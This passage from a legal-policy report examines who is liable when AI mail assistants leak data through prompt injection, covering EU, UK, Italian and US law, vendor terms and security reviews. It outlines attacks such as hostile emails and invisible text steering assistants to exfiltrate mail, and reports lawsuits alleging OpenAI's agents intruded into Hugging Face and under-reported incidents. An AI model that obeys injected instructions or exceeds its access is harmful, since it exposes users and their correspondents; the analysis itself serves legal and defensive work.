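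The condition about the risk assessment favors vendors that planned far ahead, because a vendor that listed every feature it might ever add could argue that it foresaw them all. The claimant would need to see the assessment, so the disclosure rules could matter even for deciding whether the new law applies.

The Directive also leaves unclear what a "product" is when nobody receives a copy. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules applies "placing on the market" to each individual item, so a phone sold in 2027 is a new product even if the model is older. If each new subscription to a hosted assistant counts the same way, everyone who signs up after the start date gets the new protection. If the service is one product that the vendor placed on the market years ago, new subscribers could still fall under the old rules.

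The vendor of a covered product can't escape liability by proving that its own later update introduced the defect, or that the defect arose because a necessary security update was missing. A delay like the eight months for CoSnitch would therefore be hard to defend if the victim had suffered one of the listed kinds of damage.

National parliaments must also turn the Directive into law by 9 December. In a November article, Eversheds Sutherland reported that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Individuals generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. A Spanish victim may therefore have to wait for some of these rights. Finland and Sweden are making claims slightly easier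 by dropping the word "excessive" from the difficulty requirement in step 5.

### The British proposal

The Directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, where product liability comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Northern Ireland must adopt the Directive under its special arrangements with the EU. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, concluded that the Act typically covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. A cloud-based assistant would fall outside the Act.

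On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, proposed extending product liability law to software and AI systems. According to its *Product liability* page, responses are due by 14 January 2027 and the final report is expected in late 2027. The government may or may not act on the report.

Under the proposal, victims could not claim compensation for a leaked inbox either. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) reports that the proposal covers destroyed and corrupted data but excludes leaks and breaches of data protection law. According to Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026), victims would receive a proportion of the loss for data they use both privately and for work, whereas EU rules provide no compensation for such data.

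Proving a defect could also be easier. The Law Commission lists seven principles, and a product that fails any one of them would be defective. One covers risks that the producer could reasonably have removed or materially reduced without compromising the product's benefits. The risk from a web page that runs any prompt in a link fits this description well. The risk from not strictly separating plans from email content fits it badly, because that separation makes the assistant less useful.

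Another principle concerns products that carry a materially greater risk than comparable ones available at the time. A claimant could point out that Gemini obeyed invisible text that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted. An article on Mondaq argues that having seven alternative routes to a defect could undermine the general test, which weighs all the circumstances. The objection has some force, because a product could be safer than its rivals in every respect but one and still count as defective.

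In cases with exceptional evidential difficulties, the proposal lets the defendant either accept the alleged defect and pay reduced damages, starting at 50%, or contest it and bear the burden of disproving it. If the loss is £10,000 and only the defect is in dispute, accepting costs the vendor about £5,000, while contesting costs nothing if it wins and £10,000 if it loses. Ignoring legal fees, a vendor can expect to pay less by accepting whenever it thinks its chance of winning is below one half. This gives vendors a reason to keep good logs, since those with good logs would contest and the others would mostly accept.

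English negligence law offers little to people whose data is leaked. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the High Court dismissed a customer's negligence claim against a retailer after hackers took the customer's data from it. The judge saw no need for a separate duty of care where data protection law already imposed duties, and held that distress short of a recognised psychiatric illness didn't count as damage in negligence.

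### Italy's evidence rules and the dispute in Brussels

Italy's Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September 2026, helps victims prove claims they already have. It creates no new strict liability, as Mondaq explains. It covers contractual and non-contractual claims for damage caused by the use of an AI system, which would include a claim over leaked email.

A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of system logs, risk management documents and details of human oversight. If the vendor refuses without good reason to disclose documents specified in the AI Act, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. For other evidence, the court may draw unfavourable conclusions from such a refusal. The court can also order third parties to disclose evidence and impose fines of €1,500 to €10,000 on those that refuse. An account provider such as Google might have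 to produce its record of which messages the assistant opened.

The decree also presumes causation when the damage results from a breach of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. This will rarely help someone like Tomás. The Act's strict security duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, while the duties for ordinary chatbots mainly concern transparency. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules for standalone systems until December 2027.

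Claimants can sue the vendor's liability insurer directly, and any party they hold responsible must disclose its insurance within 30 days. Consumers can sue in their local court.

| | EU Directive | UK proposal | Italian decree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the victim prove fault? | No | No | Depends on the underlying claim |
| Can a leak alone be enough? | No | No | Yes, if existing law compensates it |
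| What can the court presume? | Defect and causation | Defect, in limited cases | Causation, after a breach of the AI Act |
| Status | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Consultation open | In force |

Cyber Security 360's *IA, responsabilità penali e civili* describes the decree as partly a response to the withdrawal of the EU's AI Liability Directive in February 2025. The directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have kept national fault rules and made them easier to use, through disclosure for high-risk systems and a presumed link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. It could have covered privacy harm because it wasn't limited to a list of injuries.

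Members of the European Parliament argued over the withdrawal again in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, asked for AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

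The EU's new Product Liability Directive already makes AI companies liable in much the same way as the maker of a phone charger, but it doesn't compensate people for the loss of privacy when their mail leaks. The AI Act regulates what companies must do but doesn't give victims a right to damages. The GDPR fills much of this gap in Europe, which weakens the case for another directive specifically on leaks. Such a directive would help most with claims against companies that the GDPR treats as neither controllers nor processors.

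### Negligence in the United States

Americans also bring product liability claims over AI. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, in which a family alleges that ChatGPT caused the mental illness and suicide of a 23-year-old user. When the harm is a leaked mailbox instead of death or injury, negligence is usually the more natural claim. Under state law, the claimant must prove a duty, a breach of it, causation and damage.

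US state courts disagree about whether a company has a legal duty to protect other people's data. After hackers stole the data of about 62,000 employees of a medical centre, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) that an employer that collects such data and stores it on an internet-connected computer must take reasonable care to protect it. Georgia's Supreme Court rejected a general duty to protect personal information in *Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019), where a state department had accidentally emailed out people's Social Security numbers.

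A vendor whose assistant reads Tomás's mail resembles the employer in *Dittman*, because it chose to handle the data and controls the system. His friends have a weaker claim, since they never gave the vendor anything. They would argue that the vendor knew an inbox is mostly other people's messages.

**Breach.** Judges often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

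B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose a vendor has a million connected mailboxes, links that run prompts leak one mailbox in 10,000 each year, and the average loss is $2,000. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. If the vendor could make the page wait for the user to press a key for $50,000, not doing so would be negligent. Strict separation might reduce the product's value by $12 a year for each user, or $12 million in total, and would not be required on these numbers.

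Once a weakness has been published, attacks that exploit it are foreseeable. Only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact email, and after EchoLeak a vendor could hardly argue that a leak through an image address was unforeseeable. As under the GDPR, a vendor may be excused for an imperfect model because the weakness is unsolved, but not for failing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

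**Causation.** A third party's crime sometimes breaks the causal link between carelessness and harm. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, it generally doesn't when the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a hotel that leaves a guest's door without a working lock can still be liable if a burglar gets in. The court in *Dittman* reasoned similarly. This could also apply to a mail assistant, because the main reason to make it resist injected instructions is that strangers will send them.

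The claimant must still show that the message leaked through the assistant rather than through a reused password or the friend's phone. American courts allow broad access to the other side's documents, but usually only after the complaint survives a motion to dismiss. A victim without logs may struggle to reach that stage.

**Damage.** Many states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, a bar known as the economic loss rule. In 2009, a federal appeals court applied Massachusetts' version to reject negligence claims by banks that had borne the costs of card data stolen from the retailer TJX. In *Dittman*, the court allowed recovery because the duty to protect the data existed independently of any contract. The accounting firm would find that argument harder to make because it has a contract with the vendor. Distress alone usually isn't enough either, so the friend whose divorce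 became known might lose even in a state that recognises the duty.

Federal courts also require standing, meaning that the claimant must have suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims only for the 1,853 whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses. The false alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in the agency's files. A user whose assistant merely had a flaw like EchoLeak is in a similar position to this second group. If a stranger received the user's mail, standing is much easier to establish, particularly for intimate messages, because American law has long treated the exposure of private facts as an injury. State courts apply their own rules on standing, and some are less strict.

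### California's rule on autonomous AI

A vendor might also argue that the assistant made the decision. APIL, the English association of personal injury lawyers, has warned that a court could treat an AI system's own learning as a new event that breaks the chain of causation, which could leave victims with nobody to sue.

California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, bars this argument. Defendants who developed, modified or used the AI can't claim as a defense that it caused the harm autonomously. The law covers the accounting firm as well as the vendor. It doesn't create liability, though, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others were at fault.

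In a prompt injection case, the law would stop a vendor from blaming the model for unpredictably following instructions in an email. The vendor could still blame the criminal who wrote the email, and the ordinary rules on foreseeable crime would decide whether that defense succeeds.

### The 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI

Three lawsuits against OpenAI have drawn attention to who is responsible for an agent's actions. Where the suits involve agents, they are about misconduct by OpenAI's own agents, especially the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026. None is about an assistant hijacked through a stranger's email.

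The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's laws against unauthorised computer access and unfair competition and seeks an injunction rather than damages. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the unauthorised access knowingly or in "willful blindness".

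Florida's case began on 1 June, before the Hugging Face intrusion. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance and deceptive practices among its grounds. In September, Florida cited the agents' hacking in asking a court to prohibit the development of new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. National Law Review (2026) calls this a new suit, but Lotz mentions only a request to a court, which was probably part of the June case.

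California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports his allegation that OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 incidents but told investigators of more than 80. He wants an injunction and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

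These cases could still affect mailbox claims. A ruling on what counts as adequate safeguards for an agent would give later courts a point of comparison for mail assistants. The computer-access claim fits mailbox leaks poorly because, in a leak caused by prompt injection, the attacker, not the vendor, knowingly enters someone else's account. California's unfair competition law also requires private claimants, though not the attorney general, to have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident, but a person who has lost only their privacy may be unable to show a comparable loss.

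### Strict liability or fault

Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) gives the standard economic argument for making the party that creates a risk pay regardless of fault. Applied to mail assistants, suppose a vendor connects z mailboxes and spends x on precautions for each, which leaves an expected loss of l(x) per mailbox. If u(z) is the benefit of connecting them, the net benefit to society is

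u(z) − z × (x + l(x))

Under strict liability, the vendor pays both the cost of care, x, and the expected harm that remains, l(x), so it takes the full cost into account. Under negligence, a vendor that takes reasonable care pays only x, and victims bear the remaining loss. If reasonable care costs $2 per mailbox and leaves $1 of expected harm, a feature worth $2.50 per mailbox is profitable to launch under negligence, although it costs society $3.

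This argument is strongest for people like Tomás's friends. A customer who understands the risk can refuse the product or insist on a lower price, but the people who write to that customer can do neither. But Shavell's model also shows that victims who always receive full compensation have less reason to limit their own exposure, which matters for users who connect every account they own.

Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability for a different reason in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Negligence cases tend to focus on specific precautions the defendant should have taken. If nobody knows how to make a system safe, there may be no such precaution to name, and the larger decision to release the system goes unexamined. Prompt injection fits this description quite well. However, Weil is concerned with catastrophes, and a leaked mailbox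 is a weaker reason to treat an activity as abnormally dangerous.

By contrast, Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) proposes a negligence standard for automated systems that do a person's job more safely than a reasonable person would. An employer whose secretary falls for a phishing email is usually liable only for carelessness, so stricter rules for software would discourage companies from switching to something safer. Abbott's condition is hard for email assistants to meet. Nobody seems to have shown that they leak less information than secretaries do, and an email that fools one user's assistant may fool every other user's, whereas secretaries differ in what they fall for.

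Bryan Choi's *Crashworthy Code* (2019) assumes that software will always contain errors and borrows from the law on cars. Carmakers can't prevent every collision, but courts hold them responsible if a car protects its passengers poorly in one. Software makers would similarly be responsible for how badly their product fails. In a case like EchoLeak, a court would focus more on the image request that carried the data out through Teams than on the classifier that missed the email. This approach seems the best fit for prompt injection because it requires protections that engineers know how to build. It gives less guidance when an assistant leaks data through an ordinary reply, because sending replies is part of its job and a court would still have to decide how many of them a person should have checked.

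## Terms of service and the division of fault between vendor, employer and user

When a customer sues over a leaked mailbox, the vendor will probably rely first on the contract. Most respondents in the SEON poll held the company behind an agent responsible for a fraudulent transaction, but vendors' terms mostly assign that responsibility to the user, and they limit what the vendor pays if a court decides otherwise.

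### What consumers agree to

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the user decides what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and is responsible for the actions it takes and the content it shares on the user's behalf. The user must also supervise it in a way that suits the task, including by setting limits and reviewing what it sends. Users connect outside apps at their own risk. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) likewise make the user responsible for all "Actions", meaning anything Claude does on the user's behalf with software or other systems.

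Read literally, these clauses make Tomás responsible for a leak even if he only asked for a summary of his mail. He could reasonably reply that OpenAI's clause covers what an agent does on the user's behalf, and Anthropic's definition covers actions based on the user's own inputs. He could argue that an assistant that sends his mail to a thief is following the thief's instructions. EU law requires courts to read an unclear consumer term in the consumer's favour. Under California law, which governs OpenAI's terms for most users outside Europe, courts interpret remaining uncertainty against whoever wrote the contract. The vendor would answer that the hostile email reached the model only because Tomás connected his mailbox and asked about it.

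The warnings in these terms would not have alerted Tomás that a stranger's email can steer his assistant, although both OpenAI and Anthropic discuss this risk at length in their system cards. OpenAI tells users in capital letters not to enable an app unless they know and trust it, but a user can trust Gmail and still be at risk from the messages in it. Anthropic warns that actions may contain errors or turn out differently from what the user intended. The duty to review what the assistant sends is also of little use against a zero-click leak, because Tomás has nothing to review until the data has gone.

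OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, limit its total liability to $100 or the user's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's terms exclude all damages, even direct ones, but also set a limit of $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater, presumably in case a court rejects the exclusion. Someone who pays $20 a month could get at most $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic. Google's general US terms of May 2024 set the limit at $200 or 12 months' fees, and Microsoft's consumer agreement of 2023 sets it at one month's fee, or $10 if the service was free.

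An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. OpenAI asks only businesses for one, but Anthropic also asks consumers to cover claims related to their use of the service. If Tomás's friend sued Anthropic over the leaked email about her divorce, the wording would let Anthropic charge him for any damages and its lawyers' fees. A European court would very probably refuse to enforce the clause.

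### What employers agree to

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. Unlike consumers, the customer also gets a promise that Anthropic will protect its content as confidential information with at least reasonable care. The accounting firm could argue that an assistant that emails client files to strangers breaks this promise. But its damages would exclude lost business and couldn't exceed 12 months' fees, a limit that also covers negligence claims.

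The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement was a little more generous. A customer could claim indirect losses, such as lost clients, if OpenAI broke its promises on security or confidentiality. The total still couldn't exceed 12 months' payments unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent or had acted wilfully. A new version replaced it in January 2026. *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page on the document-tracking site ConductAtlas, quotes a clause in the new version that excludes indirect damages, and its automated summary gives the same 12-month cap.

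OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services, and ConductAtlas finds that clause in the current agreement too. The 2025 version also said that these services had not gone through the same security measures and audits as its other services. Vendors often release new agent features as previews, so the customers who try them first may have the least protection.

If the accounting firm pays €30 a month for each of 50 staff, a liability cap of 12 months' fees would be €18,000. That is less than a tenth of the €200,000 the firm could owe its clients under the GDPR.

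The indemnities are also lopsided. OpenAI and Anthropic protect business customers against claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property, but not against claims over leaked mail. The customer, in turn, must cover claims related to the data it submits, and the liability cap in Anthropic's terms doesn't limit that duty. If a firm's client sued Anthropic over leaked tax records, Anthropic could try to pass the whole cost to the firm, while the firm's own claim against Anthropic would be limited to a year's fees. The firm's best defense is an exception for claims that arise from Anthropic's own violations of law or breach of the agreement, including inadequate security under the GDPR.

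| Terms | Responsible for the assistant's actions | Most the vendor pays | Customer covers claims by third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers outside Europe | User | $100 or 12 months' payments, whichever is greater | No |
| Anthropic, consumers | User | $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater | Yes, if related to their use |
| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | Business customer | 12 months' payments, with exceptions | Yes, if related to their content |
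| Anthropic, businesses | Business customer | 12 months' fees | Yes, if related to their data |

### When the limits bind a consumer

American courts generally enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them and agreed, for instance by clicking a button. They can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, which roughly means that the company imposed it unfairly and that it is far too one-sided. California law also makes vendors' limits on liability narrower than their wording suggests. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code stops companies from contracting out of liability for fraud, wilful injury or violations of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that this also rules out caps on damages for wilful injury. Caps on damages for ordinary negligence are usually still enforceable.

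The California Consumer Privacy Act goes further and voids any contract term that limits the rights it grants. This matters for OpenAI's $100 minimum because it is less than the $107 that the Act gives a successful claimant per incident.

The arbitration clause may deter more claims than the cap. Users must take most disputes with OpenAI to a private arbitrator individually, giving up class actions and jury trials. Few lawyers would take a single case worth $240. The US Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that states generally can't forbid class action waivers in arbitration clauses. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating their account, and can still go to small claims court. If the same lawyers file at least 25 similar claims within 90 days, an arbitrator hears them in batches of up to 50.

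European consumers have a stronger position. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has nearly the same test and stops companies from excluding their duty to provide a service with reasonable care and skill. The Product Liability Directive forbids contractual limits on the liability it creates. OpenAI's European terms seem to reflect some of this, since they have a separate liability clause for consumers. ConductAtlas reports that the terms cap OpenAI's liability to business users at $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater.

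### Why they don't bind the people who wrote to the user

A contract binds the people who agreed to it. Tomás's friend never accepted the vendor's terms, so the vendor can't hold her to the liability cap, the arbitration clause or the rule that makes users responsible for what the assistant does. An indemnity changes who pays in the end but doesn't reduce her claim.

Many people whose data leaks through someone else's assistant will have their own accounts with the same vendor, which could argue that its terms apply to their claims. OpenAI's arbitration clause covers any claim relating to its services, and Anthropic's liability cap covers all damages related in any way to its services. Disney made a similar argument in 2024, when it said that a man's Disney+ subscription required him to arbitrate his claim over his wife's death after a restaurant meal. It dropped the argument after public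 criticism. A court might well hold that nobody who signs up for a chatbot expects to give up claims about a friend's mailbox, but the question is open.

An employee usually has not signed a contract with the vendor, because the employer did. But an employee suing over personal data in a work mailbox may have clicked through the vendor's user terms, and would have to check what those terms cover.

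### When the assistant gives access to a bank account

A bank could also write into its terms that customers bear any loss an AI agent causes. In the United States, such a clause can't override the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which protects consumers from unauthorised transfers and doesn't let them waive that protection.

It is hard to decide which transfers count as unauthorised. If an attacker uses a stolen password-reset email to log in and move money, the customer didn't authorise anything, and prompt reporting keeps the customer's loss small. If the customer gave the assistant the bank login and a hostile email made the assistant send the payment, the bank would point to a rule that a transfer isn't unauthorised when it is made by a person the customer gave access to. Whether software counts as such a person seems unsettled. Under OpenAI's terms, the user must monitor the account and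 promptly raise errors with the bank or payment provider.

### How courts split the loss

When several parties are at fault in an American negligence case, the jury usually assigns each a percentage of the fault, and the judge converts the percentages into dollar amounts. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the main rules, which vary between states.

If the victim is partly at fault, *comparative negligence* reduces the compensation by the victim's share. *Contributory negligence* is much harsher and gives a victim with any fault nothing. Only a few states, including Maryland, still use it. (In English law, confusingly, "contributory negligence" now means a reduction.)

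If there is more than one defendant, *several liability* makes each pay only its own share, so the victim loses whatever a bankrupt defendant can't pay. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the whole award from any one defendant, and that defendant can then try to recover the others' shares from them.

Suppose an assistant at the accounting firm leaks an email and someone loses $100,000. A jury puts 50% of the fault on the vendor, whose software let the data out, and 30% on the firm, which gave the assistant far more access than it needed. The remaining 20% goes to an employee, Leila, who approved a suspicious request without reading it. Assume the court accepts the claims and no contract limits them.

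In the first version, Leila is the victim, because the email helped a thief empty her savings. In the second, the victim is a client of the firm who did nothing wrong. The table shows what the victim receives.

| Rules | Leila, everyone can pay | Leila, only the vendor can pay | Client, everyone can pay | Client, only the vendor can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence, several liability | $80,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
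| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $80,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Contributory negligence, several liability | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Contributory negligence, joint and several liability | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Under several liability, the vendor owes Leila $50,000 and the firm owes her $30,000. In the client's case, the vendor again owes $50,000, and the firm owes its own $30,000 share plus Leila's $20,000 share, because employers are liable for what staff do in the course of their work.

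Some states moderate these results. California has divided a bankrupt party's share among the other parties in proportion to their fault. If the firm alone were bankrupt, the vendor and Leila would split its 30% five to two, and she would receive about $71,400 instead of $50,000 or $80,000.

Other states impose joint liability once a defendant's share of the fault reaches a threshold. Where the threshold is 51%, a vendor found 50% at fault for a client's $100,000 loss owes $50,000, but at 51% it could owe the full amount. An employer can also cross a threshold when its employee's share is added to its own. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury assigned 45% of the fault to an employer and 19% to its employee. The court combined the shares into 64%, above the state's 60% threshold, so the employer became jointly liable.

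The example leaves out the attacker, whom a jury would probably blame most. If the attacker got 60% and the others kept their proportions, the vendor's share would be 20%, the firm's 12% and Leila's 8%. Under plain several liability, the client would receive only $40,000, because it could not collect from an unidentified attacker. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* makes a party that failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong also liable for the wrongdoer's share. In states that follow this rule, the client could recover the full loss. The rule could matter more than the percentages when data leaks through prompt injection.

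The contracts matter again when the defendants divide the loss among themselves. If the client collects $100,000 from the firm under joint liability, the firm would want $50,000 from the vendor, but a cap of 12 months' fees probably covers that claim too. With a cap of $18,000, the firm would bear $82,000 of the loss. If Leila had instead been a consumer paying $20 a month and the cap in OpenAI's terms had held, the vendor would have owed $240 instead of $50,000.

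### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

Percentages of fault come from people, and some people blame the AI. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame in an experiment with 199 US participants recruited online. Each judged two of four invented cases with a $100,000 loss, in three phases:

1. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI system itself.
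2. They learned that the AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and divided it again among the other three.
3. They learned the rules for turning fault into money and divided it once more, while a calculator showed who would pay what.

In the first phase, 36% of participants put some fault on the AI in at least one case. One participant reasoned that the AI had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first".

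Three participants each assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but they divided it differently once the AI no longer had a share. One moved the AI's 15% to the company. Another spread it in proportion, giving the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company's share fell even though the AI's 15% had to go to the other parties.

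Blame moved to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 answers (73%) when the baseline was that the company should take over all of the AI's fault, and in 26 of 95 (27%) when the baseline was to spread that fault proportionally among the remaining parties. The second figure is better evidence of a bias against victims and users, because someone who simply scales up the remaining shares hasn't changed their view of anyone's relative fault.

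The case closest to a leaking assistant concerns an unpublished novel. The novelist emails it to a friend, an editor, who uploads it to an AI system for feedback. The company trains its AI on the upload, strangers extract long passages, and the publisher cancels a $100,000 contract. As with Tomás's friend, the victim's private text reached the AI through somebody else. But the text leaked through training, without a hostile message or access to a mailbox. Another case is closer in how the agent got its access. In that case, an agent with a shared password deletes a neighbour's business data.

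The facts of the novel case were meant to suggest that the author, who had sent an ordinary PDF despite advice to use a view-only link, was about 10% at fault. The participants' average came close to the intended split. A real jury might similarly blame a correspondent for putting a diagnosis or a password in an ordinary email, and under contributory negligence even 1% of the fault would bar that person's entire claim.

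The rules on money changed few answers. Only 10 of 258 answers from participants who had learned a rule with a sharp threshold crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. People who crossed the threshold tended to give a new argument about the facts and not mention the money. Real juries may behave differently. Best and Donohue (2012) found that juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely to put more than half the fault on the victim, though the study couldn't establish the cause.

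The participants also differed from real juries in that they had university degrees, worked alone and heard no lawyers or witnesses. They read one-line statements on whether each party could or should have prevented the harm, which probably steered them. Nobody repeated the task with the AI still on the list, so some of the change between the first two phases may come from participants simply reconsidering their answers. The figures on shifted blame come from only 74 people.

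### Who should bear the loss

The argument for holding the vendor responsible is that it has control. It designs the routes by which data can leave, holds the logs, and can repair a hosted assistant for everybody at once. It can also spread the cost over all its customers. Justice Roger Traynor used that argument in 1944 in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling*, a case about an exploding bottle, and American product liability law later grew out of it. Nguyen and colleagues add that if an assistant resembles an employee of the company that runs it, that company should answer for the assistant's whole share of the fault, as an employer would.

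But the analogy is open to dispute, because the assistant in the accounting firm's mailboxes works for the firm. It is arguably more like a temporary worker from an agency, and in such cases courts ask who controlled the work. The vendor also doesn't know whether a mailbox holds meeting invitations or medical files. If it had to pay for every leak, it would have to charge all its users for the risks of the most sensitive mailboxes, or remove features for everyone. These are fair objections to making the vendor pay for everything, but they don't excuse one that lets any link run a prompt or leaves a known attack route open.

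An employer decides which assistant to use, which accounts to connect and how much access to give it. Bush and Gray argue that an AI tool with delegated access is in effect a privileged account, and that companies are wrong to treat it as a minor convenience. They cite the Drift theft, which exposed the Salesforce data of more than 700 organisations. Employers can also buy insurance, although Bush and Gray warn that insurers have begun to ask how companies manage AI and may exclude AI incidents if there is no documented risk assessment.

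However, an employer can use only the controls the vendor provides, and these may be missing, as with EchoLeak, or broken, as when Copilot summarised confidential emails. A small firm also has little chance of negotiating a higher cap on the vendor's liability. Its share of the blame should be large if it connected client health records for no good reason, and small if it followed the vendor's instructions.

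The argument for holding the user at fault is that they granted the access, may have approved the action, and were sometimes the only person who could have noticed something odd. This is fair when someone pastes a stranger's prompt into ChatGPT or switches off confirmations after a clear warning. It is much weaker when someone only asked for a summary and had no way to grant narrower access to Gmail. Approvals also count for less once consent fatigue sets in. Madeleine Clare Elish, in work that Nguyen and colleagues draw on, calls the nearest human a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a system as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact.

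Under several liability, where each defendant owes only its own share, the correspondent bears the share of any defendant who can't pay, and none of these arguments supports that result. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception to several liability for toxic waste. The proposal wouldn't help victims if the jury had shifted the blame to them, and, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, it would be hard on small developers. It would also cover careless users, so if Tomás were 5% at fault and the vendor went bankrupt, his friend could claim the full sum from him.

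## What a security review before release should test, and who should do it

A court deciding whether a vendor took reasonable care, or whether an employer chose appropriate security, will want to know what testing took place before the assistant got access to real mailboxes. Several checks already exist, but most either predate AI assistants or examine the model without the product built around it.

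### Google's check on apps that read Gmail

Google reviews outside apps that ask for broad access to Gmail. Google's *Restricted Scopes* lists the permissions that trigger the review, which include reading mail, modifying it and composing drafts. According to Google's *Elevating user trust in our API ecosystem*, the review dates from 2018, which was years before people began connecting chatbots to their mailboxes.

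Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires the developer to publish a privacy policy, explain why narrower permissions wouldn't be enough, and film the app using each permission. If Gmail data can pass through a third-party server, an outside assessor approved by Google must also examine the app every year. That covers practically any hosted assistant from another company, because the mail passes through the vendor's servers. Google exempts apps that only the developer and a few acquaintances use, apps still in testing, and apps for internal use within one organisation. An accounting firm that built its own mail agent for its own Google Workspace accounts could therefore skip the review.

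The outside assessment is the Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA), which the App Defense Alliance, an industry group, describes as "based 100%" on a general standard for web application security. According to the group's *Update 03-29-2023* (2023), it cut the requirements from 134 to 73, and an app must satisfy all of them. *CASA*, a listing by the security testing company Fluid Attacks, includes headings for authentication, access control, and the handling of input and output.

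inbox.dog, an email product that went through the assessment, describes an automated scan of the whole application, a check by an authorised lab, repair of every finding and a yearly renewal. The scanner sends a website known web attacks and reports which ones get through. It doesn't email a mailbox and watch what a language model does with the message.

A CASA assessment is still worth having because the standard behind it covers old flaws such as server-side request forgery, which let stolen text out of Copilot through Bing. But nothing in the published descriptions of CASA suggests that it tests whether a hostile email can steer an app. According to the Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* (2026), the alliance's AI assessments were still "under development" in May 2026.

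The review also doesn't seem to cover Google's own assistant, Gemini. Google wrote the rules for outside developers who request access, and they require the yearly assessment when a third-party server is involved. They don't mention Gemini. So an outside lab has to assess ChatGPT's access to Gmail, but apparently not Gemini's access to the same mailbox. Google may well test Gemini more strictly than it tests anyone else, but outsiders can't check.

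Google has also changed its usage quotas for Gmail, Calendar and Drive since 1 May 2026, partly to limit large-scale copying of data through agent tools. A quota could slow a thief copying a whole mailbox, but it would not prevent the theft of a single password-reset email.

### Connector directories and vendors' own tests

Anthropic keeps a directory of connectors that it has vetted, and users can add others. It advises testing those others in a sandbox before giving them access to real data. The company also explains that vetting can become outdated, because the operator of a tool on a remote server can change what the tool does after approval without the agent detecting the change. A tool installed on the user's own computer stays at a version that the user can inspect.

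Some review is better than none. Niu and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,184 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's official marketplace. But even a Gmail connector that isn't malicious will deliver an attacker's email to the model.

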